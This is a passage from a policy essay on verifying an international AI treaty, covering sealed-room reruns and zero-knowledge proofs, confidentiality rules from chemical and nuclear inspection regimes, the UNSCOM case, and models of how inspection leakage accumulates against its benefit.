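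7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the room, by default just the hashes that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

If the site cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different output, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

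Neither side needs to trust the other's chips. The only shared parts are simple optical components, which both sides can examine under a microscope. Cankaya chose this approach because researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics for nuclear inspections that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The inspecting party would still accumulate hashes. It could not recover the traffic from them, but Cankaya expects the two sides to agree on a fixed amount of traffic per hash. If they did, the number of hashes would show how busy the servers were. Ten years of hashes would give a rival a detailed record of Site 1's quiet and busy periods, even if batching blurred the exact times. The site could hide this by sending dummy traffic to keep the volume constant, though that would use some network capacity. If the site also published its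 manifest in outline, labeling some hashes as answers to users and others as file downloads, the rival could track the mix of work as well.

### Faults that carry messages

The inspecting party's computer in the sealed room handles model weights, customer data and training data. It cannot send them out, because the other computers would detect an output they had not produced. But it can deliberately give a wrong verdict. The mismatch blocks the result but still gives the people outside some information. The draft therefore says that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and that the two sides should agree in advance on a fault rate above which they become suspicious.

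A single fault may leak more than one bit. Suppose inspectors issue 1,000 challenges at each visit, each result leaves separately, and the states tolerate one fault per visit. The computer could then leak almost 10 bits per visit through which challenge it spoils. Forty visits to Site 1 could leak about 400 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key, and 800 visits could leak nearly 8,000. Releasing one combined result per visit would cut the leak to one bit per visit, but a single accidental fault would then hold up the results of the other 999 challenges.

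Innocent faults make the agreed rate hard to set. Cankaya notes that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or software that misjudged an unusual case. If the states treated every fault as a violation, false alarms would quickly wreck the agreement. If they tolerated many faults, the inspecting party's computer could hide messages among them, and a cheating site could hide violations. The draft requires a procedure that attributes each anomaly to error or malice, but leaves its design to later work. It also leaves open how much leakage from faults and retries would be acceptable.

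One way to leak less is to issue fewer challenges. According to Cankaya, 1,000 clean checks would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that more than 0.3 percent of the records were false. The draft needs that precision because it is meant to catch small misuses, such as an approved model answering forbidden requests. A forbidden training run at Site 1 would use almost a third of the site's chip-hours in a quarter. If a similar share of the records were false, eight random checks would be 95 percent likely to include a false one. A treaty with a narrow compliance question could therefore need far fewer checks, which would leave fewer chances for a fault.

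### Weaknesses and objections

The draft fits the treaty in the running example imperfectly, because that treaty limits training. The cheapest taps sit where users' requests enter and answers leave, but most training traffic stays inside the cluster, on much faster links. Cankaya suggests verifying the everyday use of models first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

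A site might also bypass the taps by smuggling information out through radio signals or its power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders could realistically hold such channels below a few thousand bits per second but should not expect to close them. Even 1,000 bits per second would carry about a gigabyte in three months. That is far too little for chips in separate buildings to train a model together by the usual methods, but it is enough for more than 100 million words of secret answers.

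Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These figures are targets, because nobody has built the complete system. Nobody has built the tap's traffic filter as a fixed circuit either, and the most advanced one Cankaya found was a reprogrammed network switch. Other open questions are how to power the equipment, install it securely and raise an alarm when the computers disagree. The draft describes its account of possible attacks as underdeveloped.

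One reader of the draft on the forum LessWrong argued that exact reruns would require a site to freeze all its software or retest it after every update, and that this burden would drive both honest and dishonest work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that running a finished model usually gives identical results under identical conditions. The reader accepted this but maintained that training was harder to reproduce exactly.

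Cankaya proposes that AI agents in the sealed room judge whether work complied with the rules, and readers expected these agents to raise many false alarms. A cheater could keep its violations at about the same rate as the false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore both. This objection is the most damaging because Cankaya relies on a condition for deterrence from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, which assumes that detection leads to a finding of guilt. Under that condition, the chance of detection times the penalty for being caught must exceed the gain from cheating. Another reader suspected that the site would have too much influence over the sampling rules, the allowed faults and the way its work mapped to hashes.

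A reader also pointed out that the system cannot check data centers that the inspecting party does not know about. Cankaya agreed and said this was outside the draft's scope. States would still need to track chips, and the registers and purchase records involved would accumulate as described earlier.

### Proofs without a sealed room

Cankaya's alternative plan replaces the sealed room with digital zero-knowledge proofs. The site would rerun the computation itself and produce a short mathematical proof that the committed data gave the claimed result. The inspecting party could check the proof without seeing the data. None of its computers would handle the site's secrets, which would remove the leak through deliberate faults.

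The main obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens, a rate of about 108 proofs per chip per day. Random sampling makes this more practical. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. If 100 more chips only made proofs, a day without a failed proof would show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation, but that extrapolates far beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

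Current systems for proving facts about AI models usually hide the weights but publish the model's structure, including the number of layers, which a rival would need to learn only once. Researchers have built a version that hides the structure of one older type of model, mainly used for images, and leaks only its approximate size. The proofs also work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions, and the order in which they do so affects the last digits of the result. Reproducing that rounding exactly in a proof is still an unsolved problem.

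Even a perfect proof with no overhead would hide only the information behind the answer, not the answer itself. If inspectors could choose each threshold after seeing the previous answer, seventeen perfect proofs would reveal the size of the declared run just as seventeen plain answers would. If the question were fixed, 800 proofs would reveal the same information as 800 verdicts. The composition formulas for privacy losses apply to noisy statistics whether or not they are reported with proofs.

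Proofs could help most where inspectors need to compare sites. The state could commit to the chip registers of all 20 sites and prove each quarter that no serial number appeared twice and that the total matched its declaration. This would take far less computation than rerunning a model. If inspectors had checked on site that the registers were accurate, they would detect the same chips being shown at two sites without learning which sites exchange equipment. A similar proof could add up the computation of sites that worked on the same run, though the state would have to disclose which sites those were or prove something about every possible combination. Over ten years, inspectors would receive 40 yes-or-no answers to each question. If any answer were no, the state would have to open some of the registers to explain it, which would reveal part of what the earlier proofs had hidden.

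## Treaty rules on keeping, sharing and reusing inspection records

The effect of an inspection record depends on who keeps it, for how long, and what they may compare it with. States have written some of the most detailed rules on these points for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, so the rules have to protect both trade and national secrets.

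### What chemical weapons inspectors may keep

The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body set up by the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the OPCW require only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record information they come across that is unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only relevant facts.

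Under what negotiators call managed access, the inspected state may take whatever measures it thinks necessary to protect its secrets, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. It might cover equipment, choose the inspectors' route or let them into only some rooms. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that the United Kingdom tried a version of managed access in four practice inspections at its military facilities and concluded that inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store effectively.

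The OPCW's revised Policy on Confidentiality (2017) treats inspectors' clothes and instruments as possible sources of information, presumably because they can carry chemical traces off the site. Inspectors may therefore have to change clothes, clean their instruments or leave an instrument behind. If they still collect confidential information that is irrelevant to the inspection, they may not share it, even within their team, and must return it or destroy it under the inspected state's supervision.

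Photographs, plans and diagrams may stay locked up at the facility, where inspectors consult them during visits. At Site 1, a locked cabinet could hold the floor plans, the chip register and the job logs. This protects long documents better than short facts, because an inspector could not memorize 100,000 serial numbers but could easily remember that the site reaches 40 percent of peak speed.

Nothing that the inspected state regards as confidential may leave the site unless the state consents or has received a copy. This may be the most useful rule for an AI treaty, because it lets the state build the same file on itself that the inspectors are building. Without copies, the state would not know exactly what the inspectors held, so it could not calculate cumulative leakage. The inspectors may still report a finding over the state's objection if they consider it relevant after full consultation.

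### When combined records become more secret

Part V of the policy sets three levels of secrecy, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, based on how much damage a disclosure could do. The state that supplies information chooses its level. Staff who write a new document should take account of the levels of related documents, but Part V has no explicit rule about combinations of information.

Part VI has a rule for documents that staff produce by combining or analyzing information. Such a document must carry at least the classification level of its most sensitive source, and a higher level if it is more sensitive than any of its sources. This goes further than section 1.7(e) of the American executive order, which permits officials to classify a revealing compilation but does not require them to.

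Suppose an AI treaty copied the rule, and its staff held the two reports on Site 1's total chips and its declared run, both marked Restricted. An analyst who combined them with the company's investor briefing in a memo about the 6,000 unexplained chips would have to classify the memo above Restricted. But the rule applies only when somebody at the organization writes the combination down. A government that already had both reports could find the 6,000 figure itself by subtraction, and the reports would still be marked Restricted.

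The annex requires the OPCW to give every member state the others' declarations and general reports on the results of verification, even when the information has a high secrecy level. States may use the information only in connection with the convention, and must explain how they handle it if asked. An adequate explanation can be little more than an assurance that they protect it as they would comparable secrets of their own. Such an assurance does not let other states check whether an intelligence analyst has read a declaration for some other purpose.

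The controls on the OPCW's own staff are stricter. Staff see only what their work requires, and the organization logs who opened a confidential record and when. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to its information. As far as effective verification allows, the organization also stores records under codes so that a reader cannot tell which facility a record describes.

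Both kinds of control would work less well for AI data centers. Calling a facility "Site 1" would not hide its identity if it were the only one with 100,000 chips. An AI inspectorate also could not divide its records strictly by facility, because a person or trusted software has to compare the registers to find chips that a state has shown at two sites.

### What happens after a breach

If a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's director-general has to investigate. The policy defines a breach to include any unauthorized disclosure, whatever the intention or consequences. When an investigation takes more than three months, the director-general should report on its progress. Disputes between a state and the organization can go to a commission of 20 people, four from each of the convention's five regions.

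The penalties are modest for inspectors who have left the OPCW. The director-general can censure them, bar them from working there again and withhold financial entitlements, such as money from the provident fund. In serious cases the director-general can also lift their immunity so that a national court can try them. The annex exempts the organization from liability for its staff's breaches. An AI company that paid a former inspector $500,000 a year could easily make up for the lost entitlements, so an AI treaty would probably have to rely more on criminal law.

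Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, although the annex's general ban on disclosure has no end date. If an AI inspectorate used the same terms, an inspector who left after its first year would be released from the agreement in the sixth, when Site 1 would still have the same floor plan and four more years of visits ahead.

The breach rules also barely cover the mosaic effect. An official who works out a secret from two declarations they are entitled to read has disclosed nothing. The official's government might be breaking its promise to use the information only for the convention, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

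### IAEA rules and centrifuge plants

The IAEA also binds its staff to protect industrial secrets. According to Greco, its model agreement for states without nuclear weapons generally prevents it from passing on what it learns, even to other governments. The agency must ask for only the minimum information about facilities, and can examine some of it on the state's premises. Inspectors need the state's approval, and the state may send escorts with them. The IAEA deliberately combines records in its State evaluations, so the main protection is that the combined information stays inside the agency.

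Greco judged that the IAEA had handled secrets well, with few allegations of misconduct and none very significant. He was more concerned that it was too secretive, because governments needed early information about the spread of nuclear weapons in order to respond.

US regulations add requirements for complementary access, the IAEA's visits to check for undeclared activities. Under eCFR's *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, a US government team must be present, and the IAEA may not receive information "of direct national security significance". Because the rule covers only "direct" significance, it could still let the IAEA receive details that become significant only when combined.

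At centrifuge plants, the agency also limits how often inspectors see the most sensitive rooms. These plants enrich uranium for reactor fuel, but an operator could rearrange the pipes between machines to make material for a bomb. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned the technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, on a system called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice, typically 4 to 12 times a year at a medium-sized plant.

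Secrecy was one reason for restricting access, because the owners did not want competitors or would-be bomb makers to learn their designs. It is probably not the only reason for the limit on visits, since each visit also takes inspectors' time and disrupts the plant. A cap on visits does little to hide the shape of a machine, which an inspector can see on the first day. It does more to protect facts that change, such as how the plant is running.

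Fewer visits also catch fewer violations. Suppose inspectors at Site 1 examined no past records and visited on random days to catch a forbidden 29-day run in progress. With 12 visits a year, they would have about a 63 percent chance of visiting at least once during the run. With four visits, the chance would be about 28 percent. Inspectors who can read past records do not need to visit during the run, so a treaty that caps visits to protect secrets has to allow either more missed violations or more detailed records.

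### Preparing for what inspectors might combine

An inspected state can also study itself as a foreign analyst would. The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) set out how the American military should do this before inspections and overflights. Specially trained teams advised military sites and contractors' plants that asked for help. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied analysis of published literature, images and technology transfer. Other analysts assessed how vulnerable American secrets were to the kinds of inspection that a treaty allowed.

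The choice of subjects suggests that officials saw the visit as one source of information among several. If a journal article had already described half of a process, a site would need to be more careful about the half that an inspector might see. An equivalent team at Site 1 would start with the investor briefing, the satellite images and the laboratory's papers, then decide which further details inspectors could safely learn.

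The instruction assigns responsibilities but does not report results, so it is evidence that the military took the problem seriously, not that the program solved it. It also does not require anyone to review what earlier inspections had disclosed. Teams may have done so anyway, particularly as the Defense Intelligence Agency was to help develop databases, but a treaty with 800 visits would need a rule requiring such reviews.

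### UNSCOM in Iraq

The best-known case of intelligence agencies reusing inspections comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had little staff or equipment of its own. Governments lent it inspectors, the United States flew U-2 spy planes for it, and several countries gave it intelligence.

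From the mid-1990s, some UNSCOM inspectors secretly listened to Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. In early 1999, American officials, most of them unnamed, confirmed to reporters that American intelligence personnel had worked with the inspectors and that Washington had benefited from the eavesdropping. The Iraqi units suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so intercepts that were useful for the legitimate purpose of checking compliance could also show how to find him.

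Other claims remain allegations. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, accused the United States of taking over the operation for its own purposes. Press reports claimed American agents had hidden listening equipment in the inspectors' monitoring system without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Critics alleged that information from inspections helped American and British planners choose targets for the bombing of Iraq in December 1998. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that he had let any government use the commission to spy, and American officials said they had been trying to help UNSCOM find weapons.

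For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, partly as an excuse to obstruct them, and the disclosures lent support to that accusation. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. An AI inspectorate that borrowed engineers from national agencies would face the same difficulty, because the engineers would eventually return to those agencies.

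UNSCOM is an extreme case because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country. Two states that signed an AI treaty could each retaliate against misuse by expelling the other's inspectors. But the threat of expulsion works only if the inspected party discovers the misuse, and outsiders learned about the eavesdropping in Iraq largely because insiders disclosed it.

### Who holds the records

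Most treaties between two states have no independent body between the inspectors and their government. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) classified 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements for *Who Watches?*, a short research project published by Uppsala University. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms from two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other. In agreements with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53 percent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26 percent, and an outside body inspected in 21 percent.

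These figures describe what states have agreed to, not what worked best. Institutions conducted 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which follow up a suspicion. Based on this, Chennery and colleagues suggest that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. Thirteen cases are too few to establish this, and large treaties may simply be more likely to include both institutions and challenge inspections.

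When treaty parties inspect each other, each state's rival keeps the records of its facilities. Under the INF Treaty, according to Greco, inspectors could disclose what they learned only with the permission of the government that had sent them. The Soviet Union thus had no say over what the United States did with the notes American inspectors took at Votkinsk. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe went further, requiring a joint group of members to ensure that all members used information "solely for the purposes of this Treaty". But the group could act only by consensus, so a state that misused information could block any response.

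An AI treaty could set up an international inspection body and still give rival states the inspection records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Site 1 example, and require approval for runs above 10^22. A Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. It would give the United States and China everything it received or produced, and under the draft text it "does not filter or withhold information" from them.

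Other articles of the draft are much more protective. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and after a challenge inspection they may pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement. The technical body must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's rules as a precedent for this. But a state must also hand over copies of a partly or fully trained model if the technical body asks for them. Read literally, the sharing rule would then send a laboratory's model to both Washington and Beijing. A final treaty would presumably add an exception, but without one, that single sentence on sharing could undo the draft's careful limits on what inspectors collect.

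The registers would also accumulate, because every 90 days each state would report the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips in clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s. In ten years each rival would receive about 40 complete registers of the other's chips and of every other member state's. The draft does not entitle the other members to these unfiltered records.

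| Regime | Who holds the inspection records | Who else receives information |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | The rival government | Anyone that government permits |
| IAEA safeguards | An international agency | Generally no other state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The OPCW, with some plans locked up at the facility | All members receive declarations and general reports |
| 2025 draft on superintelligence | An international technical body | The United States and China receive everything |

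Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their proposed agreement might leak sensitive information. They accept this because the two countries trust each other so little that each would want to check compliance for itself. If the agency withheld its evidence, a government that suspected it of bias or incompetence might leave the treaty rather than accept its word.

The inspected party would reveal much less to its rival if an agency inspected the 20 sites and released only a pass or a fail each time. The rival would receive 800 verdicts instead of the 800 reports it would get under the draft's rule. The states could compromise by letting each side's analysts read the evidence in a locked room at the agency when they doubted a verdict. The analysts would still remember the important numbers, but the rival could not load the files into its own computers and search them again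 in 2035.

### Budgets, reviews and rotation

A treaty could also try to limit the accumulation of information directly. The simplest leakage budget counts visits, as the limited-frequency rule does. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, or up to 200 in ten years. This would limit disruption, but their draft also provides for continuous monitoring of chip use, with no such cap. A budget that counted only visits would leave out most of the information released through monitoring.

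If a treaty sets a formal budget in bits or in epsilon, the differential privacy parameter, somebody has to track how much of it has been used. If the inspected party did this, it could declare the budget spent whenever an inspection became awkward. If the inspecting party did, it could decide that its own questions had used very little of it. Both could instead run the same published formula on the same list of releases, which is another reason for the inspected party to have copies of everything. They could still disagree about which releases to count.

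To address the problem that no single report reveals, the inspected party's analysts would reread all the old reports before each visit, add current public information and work out what the next report would reveal in combination with them. If they did this before each of the 800 visits, they would read old reports 319,600 times, once for each pair of visits. Quarterly reviews would cut that to 15,600, and language models could do much of the first reading.

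The analysts could then suggest a different route, a less precise number or a later date. They could not withhold the answer to the compliance question, and a sudden change in a report's format might attract attention. The review would also create a new danger, because a spy who stole the analysts' file explaining what the reports revealed together would not need the reports.

Rotating inspectors keeps any one of them from becoming too familiar with a site. A permanent team of five might make all 40 visits to Site 1, whereas with a new team each time, 200 people would each see the site once. Suppose each inspector had a 1 percent chance of eventually selling what they knew, however often they had visited. The chance that at least one would do so would be about 5 percent with the permanent team and 87 percent with rotation, though each inspector who sold information under rotation would know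 much less.

Rotating inspectors gives little protection against a rival government, which can collect every team's notes and interview all 200 people. Rotation is more useful when an international agency employs the inspectors and keeps their notes from their governments. It also makes inspections less effective, because the familiarity that reveals secrets also helps inspectors notice changes such as a new wall.

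States can sometimes force a change of inspectors. The treaty on conventional forces let each member strike any individual from another's list of inspectors, according to Greco, while the INF Treaty required a state to give a reason for rejecting most inspectors. An inspected party could use a right like the first to remove the most perceptive inspector, and nobody could prove that this was its motive.

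### Why deletion is hard to verify

A rule to delete old records would need to leave inspectors enough to detect slow violations. Detecting a forbidden run on Site 1's 6,000 unexplained chips would take at least 16 months of records. If the treaty let inspectors keep two years of reports, which is eight from Site 1, their estimate of the site's efficiency would typically be off by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points if they kept all 40. But a run on fewer than about 4,000 chips would take longer than two years, and inspectors might not see it as one job.

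The larger difficulty is that the inspected party cannot tell whether the other side has complied. The OPCW requires witnesses when it destroys confidential material, and keeps a register of what it has destroyed. A witness can confirm that one copy is gone, and a commitment made when the record was created can prove that the destroyed file was the right one, but neither can show that nobody made another copy.

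A government could also destroy every report but keep the conclusions. One sentence giving Site 1's efficiency and number of unexplained chips would preserve much of what took ten years to learn. Inspectors would remember such facts even if nobody wrote them down.

Deletion rules would still have some value. A government that had promised to destroy its records could not openly cite them, and an official who revealed that they still existed would expose a violation. But an inspected party can enforce a limit on what leaves the building far more easily than a promise about what happens to records afterwards, so it has good reason to negotiate for that limit before deletion rules.

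## Whether accumulated leakage outweighs the benefit of inspection

Rules on records can reduce what a rival learns from 800 visits, but they can't eliminate it. States therefore have to decide whether the benefit of inspection outweighs the remaining leakage.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors would learn more than whether each side is complying. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should both gain from limits that preserve their relative strength and save money. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is fear of cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this is insufficient because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

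In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. An agreement is possible only if some level of access meets two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that the monitored state is better off not cheating, and they must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the knowledge, by attacking or building up its forces, than keep the agreement.

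If we leave out the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that inspectors detect a program that hasn't yet succeeded, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the program's cost. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most the inspecting state could offer for compliance.

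Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, and a secret training run has a 20 percent chance each quarter of producing a decisive model. The inspectors then need at least a 62.5 percent chance per quarter of detecting it. If G were 20, 12.5 percent would be enough.

If inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, the states could always agree on enough access, however tempting cheating was. Collateral information limits how much access they can agree on. If any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating revealed too much, the states could still reach a deal when G was 20, but not when it was 40.

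Coe and Vaynman tie the danger to how open the inspected state is, not to how long it has been open. The mosaic effect suggests that the ceiling would fall as records accumulated. If it started at 50 percent and fell by two points at each quarterly visit, the deal that needed 12.5 percent would become unsafe at the 19th visit, in the fifth year. A state that expected this might refuse to sign. Whether inspection remains worthwhile therefore depends largely on how long the value of records about a rival keeps growing before it levels off, if it does.

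Historical evidence shows that governments reason this way. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for Saddam Hussein's safety, since inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that guarded him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss this danger. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

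The INF Treaty negotiations ended better. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed the kind of monitoring eventually used at Votkinsk, which covered a single factory and kept the technical details of permitted missiles secret. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this plan, but they judged that it would reveal much less and still detect enough. A better design can therefore allow more inspection before leakage outweighs the benefit.

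Espionage is probably not the only reason arms control is rare. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that this did not seem to be the case at the time of writing. Vaynman's later book gives more weight to domestic politics. It argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leadership can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

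### Better analysis and demands for more access

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, considered how new technologies would affect this conflict and expected small satellites to make agreements more likely. Satellites photograph a military base whether or not a treaty exists, so inspections do not reveal its location.

Tools that need the other side's permission are harder to assess. Vaynman introduced the idea of demonstrable control over information for these tools. The two states must be able to limit what a tool collects, and the inspecting state must be able to prove it has kept to the limit. Human inspectors don't meet this standard, because an escort can't find out what they remember. A fixed camera is easier to control, because the states can agree on its resolution and direction.

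Vaynman expected AI to severely weaken demonstrable control. An inspected state used to have a good sense of what it needed to hide, but it can no longer tell which details are dangerous once its rival can use AI to combine many sources. The rival could reassure the inspected state by explaining how its analysis works, but that would reveal the rival's own secrets. Vaynman concluded that AI would make arms control agreements less likely. This was a forecast, but Lermen and colleagues gave it some support by showing that language models can match old forum posts to their writers.

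Building on this work, Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the problems of verification make one another worse. An inspected state that fears what its rival could infer hands over less data. The rival is then less sure about compliance, so it improves its analysis. This recovers some of its ability to detect cheating but also lets it infer more about everything else. The inspected state assumes the worst and restricts access further, while the rival asks for more. Technically stronger monitoring can therefore make agreement harder.

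Domestic politics can add to the pressure. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that technical evidence limits how much doubt is reasonable but doesn't settle how much a government should tolerate. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, for example, experts knew that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects similar arguments about how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Opponents of a treaty could use any remaining doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would make the inspected state more afraid of spying.

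His main remedy is filterability, which means keeping the compliance answer separate from all other information. A technical body would specify what each monitoring channel could reveal, limit how long anyone could keep the data, and test how much each channel leaked when inspectors asked repeatedly or combined the answers with other data. These tests would measure the mosaic effect directly.

The closest evidence Daley cites is recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but it did not cover a whole treaty or an adversary with a state's resources. The safeguards also could not limit what intelligence agencies infer from their own sources, and Daley hopes only to slow the cycle.

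Daley's case depends on how strongly each round of restrictions leads to the next, but he gives no estimate of this. Suppose the first round cuts access by 10 units and each later round is half as large as the one before. The total loss would approach 20 units, which an agreement might survive. If each round were instead 20 percent larger than the one before, access would collapse. The INF negotiations are evidence that better design can stop such a cycle, although the negotiators did not have to consider what a language model might find in the records.

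### Why leakage may matter less

A rival may learn much of the same information without a treaty. Some is already public, as the estimates of Google's Omaha site show, and some is easy to steal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company then met the third of RAND's five security levels, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a leading intelligence service. Companies' security may have improved since.

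If a rival had a 60 percent chance of stealing a secret anyway, an inspection that revealed it would add, on average, only 40 percent of the harm of losing it. That share would vary from secret to secret. For example, hackers who copy a company's files may not learn which door the guards leave unlocked, and inspectors who notice it could help the hackers' government plan its next theft.

Inspectors could also learn much less per visit. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would give inspectors only fingerprints of the traffic.

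Even answers this small reveal something when combined. If 80 percent of Site 1's chips were busy, challenges to 1,000 of them would typically give the proportion to within 1.3 percentage points. Like the stored fingerprints, forty such readings would form a record of how busy the site had been. The value of that record would depend on how quickly old entries become less useful.

### How quickly AI secrets age

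A simple model can show the effect of aging. Suppose each quarterly visit to Site 1 gives the rival one unit of useful secrets, and each unit loses half its value over a fixed period, its half-life. After n visits, the rival's stock is

(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where r = 2^(−1/h)

Here h is the half-life in quarters, and r is the share of a secret's value that survives from one visit to the next. With a half-life of six months, r is about 0.71, and the stock levels off near 3.4 units. With a half-life of ten years, r is about 0.98, and the stock reaches about 29 units after 40 visits and is still growing.

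| Half-life | After 4 visits | After 12 visits | After 40 visits | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Two years | 3.5 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| Ten years | 3.9 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 58.2 |
| No aging | 4 | 12 | 40 | None |

The half-life makes little difference in the first year, so the states would learn very little about the long-run danger from a trial year of inspections. The half-life matters a great deal if inspections end. Two years after the last visit, the rival's stock of short-lived secrets would be worth about 0.2 units, and its stock of ten-year secrets about 25.

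A small share of lasting secrets can also account for much of the total. If nine-tenths of what each visit reveals has a half-life of six months and one-tenth has a half-life of ten years, the stock after 40 visits is about 6 units, and nearly half of it comes from the lasting tenth. An inspected party that can withhold only some information should protect that tenth first.

Details of particular training runs, such as the date of the next one, probably belong in the short-lived class. Training methods may too, judging by how quickly competitors have caught up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing how it was trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that it said produced comparable results. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the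 best models overall by about three months on average.

That estimate is weak evidence about how long a secret lasts. It compares test scores, and a company can match a competitor's score by using a different method, training on the competitor's outputs or preparing for the tests. It also covers only released models, so a laboratory's unreleased work could be further ahead. Even if the average lag is short, a few methods could stay secret for years. A lag of three months can also matter a lot if a lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, as Daley says is possible.

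The layout of Site 1 and the location of its military work would stay useful for much longer. So would knowledge of habits, such as how a state reacts when inspectors come close to something it wants to hide. Information about national computing capacity probably falls in between, since operators replace chips every few years. The secrets that last longest are therefore more about buildings, people and military uses than about the AI methods that companies worry about.

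The model overstates the leakage of fixed facts, because an inspector learns a floor plan once, not 40 times. A ten-year secret reaches 29 units only if each visit reveals a new part of it, as might happen if the secret is how a military program is growing. The model also understates the harm from the mosaic effect, because it adds up the values of records that are worth more in combination. If harm grew with the square of the stock, the ten-year stock would be about 73 times as harmful as the six-month one, instead of 8.5 times.

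Better analysis could also cancel out aging. If a secret lost half its value every two years but improved software doubled what analysts could extract from old records over the same period, the value would not fall. After 40 visits the stock would be 40 units instead of about 12.

To decide whether to allow inspections, a state would have to compare this stock with what it gains by inspecting its rival. Suppose it thinks that an undetected forbidden run by the rival would do as much harm as 500 units of leaked secrets, and that inspections would cut the chance of one from 10 percent to 5. The benefit is then worth 25 units, which would justify inspections if the state's secrets had a half-life of six months but not if they had a half-life of ten years. If inspections cut the chance to 2 percent, the benefit would be 40 units, enough to justify them in either case.

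The figures are invented, and real governments would disagree about all of them. A state that is ahead in AI might place a high value on protecting its secrets and a low value on detecting its rival's violations, while the state behind might do the reverse. But the comparison shows that cumulative leakage counts against inspection only when its harm is large relative to the harm of the violations that inspection would prevent. Evidence that some information leaks is not enough to establish that.

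### When a mosaic claim can justify anything

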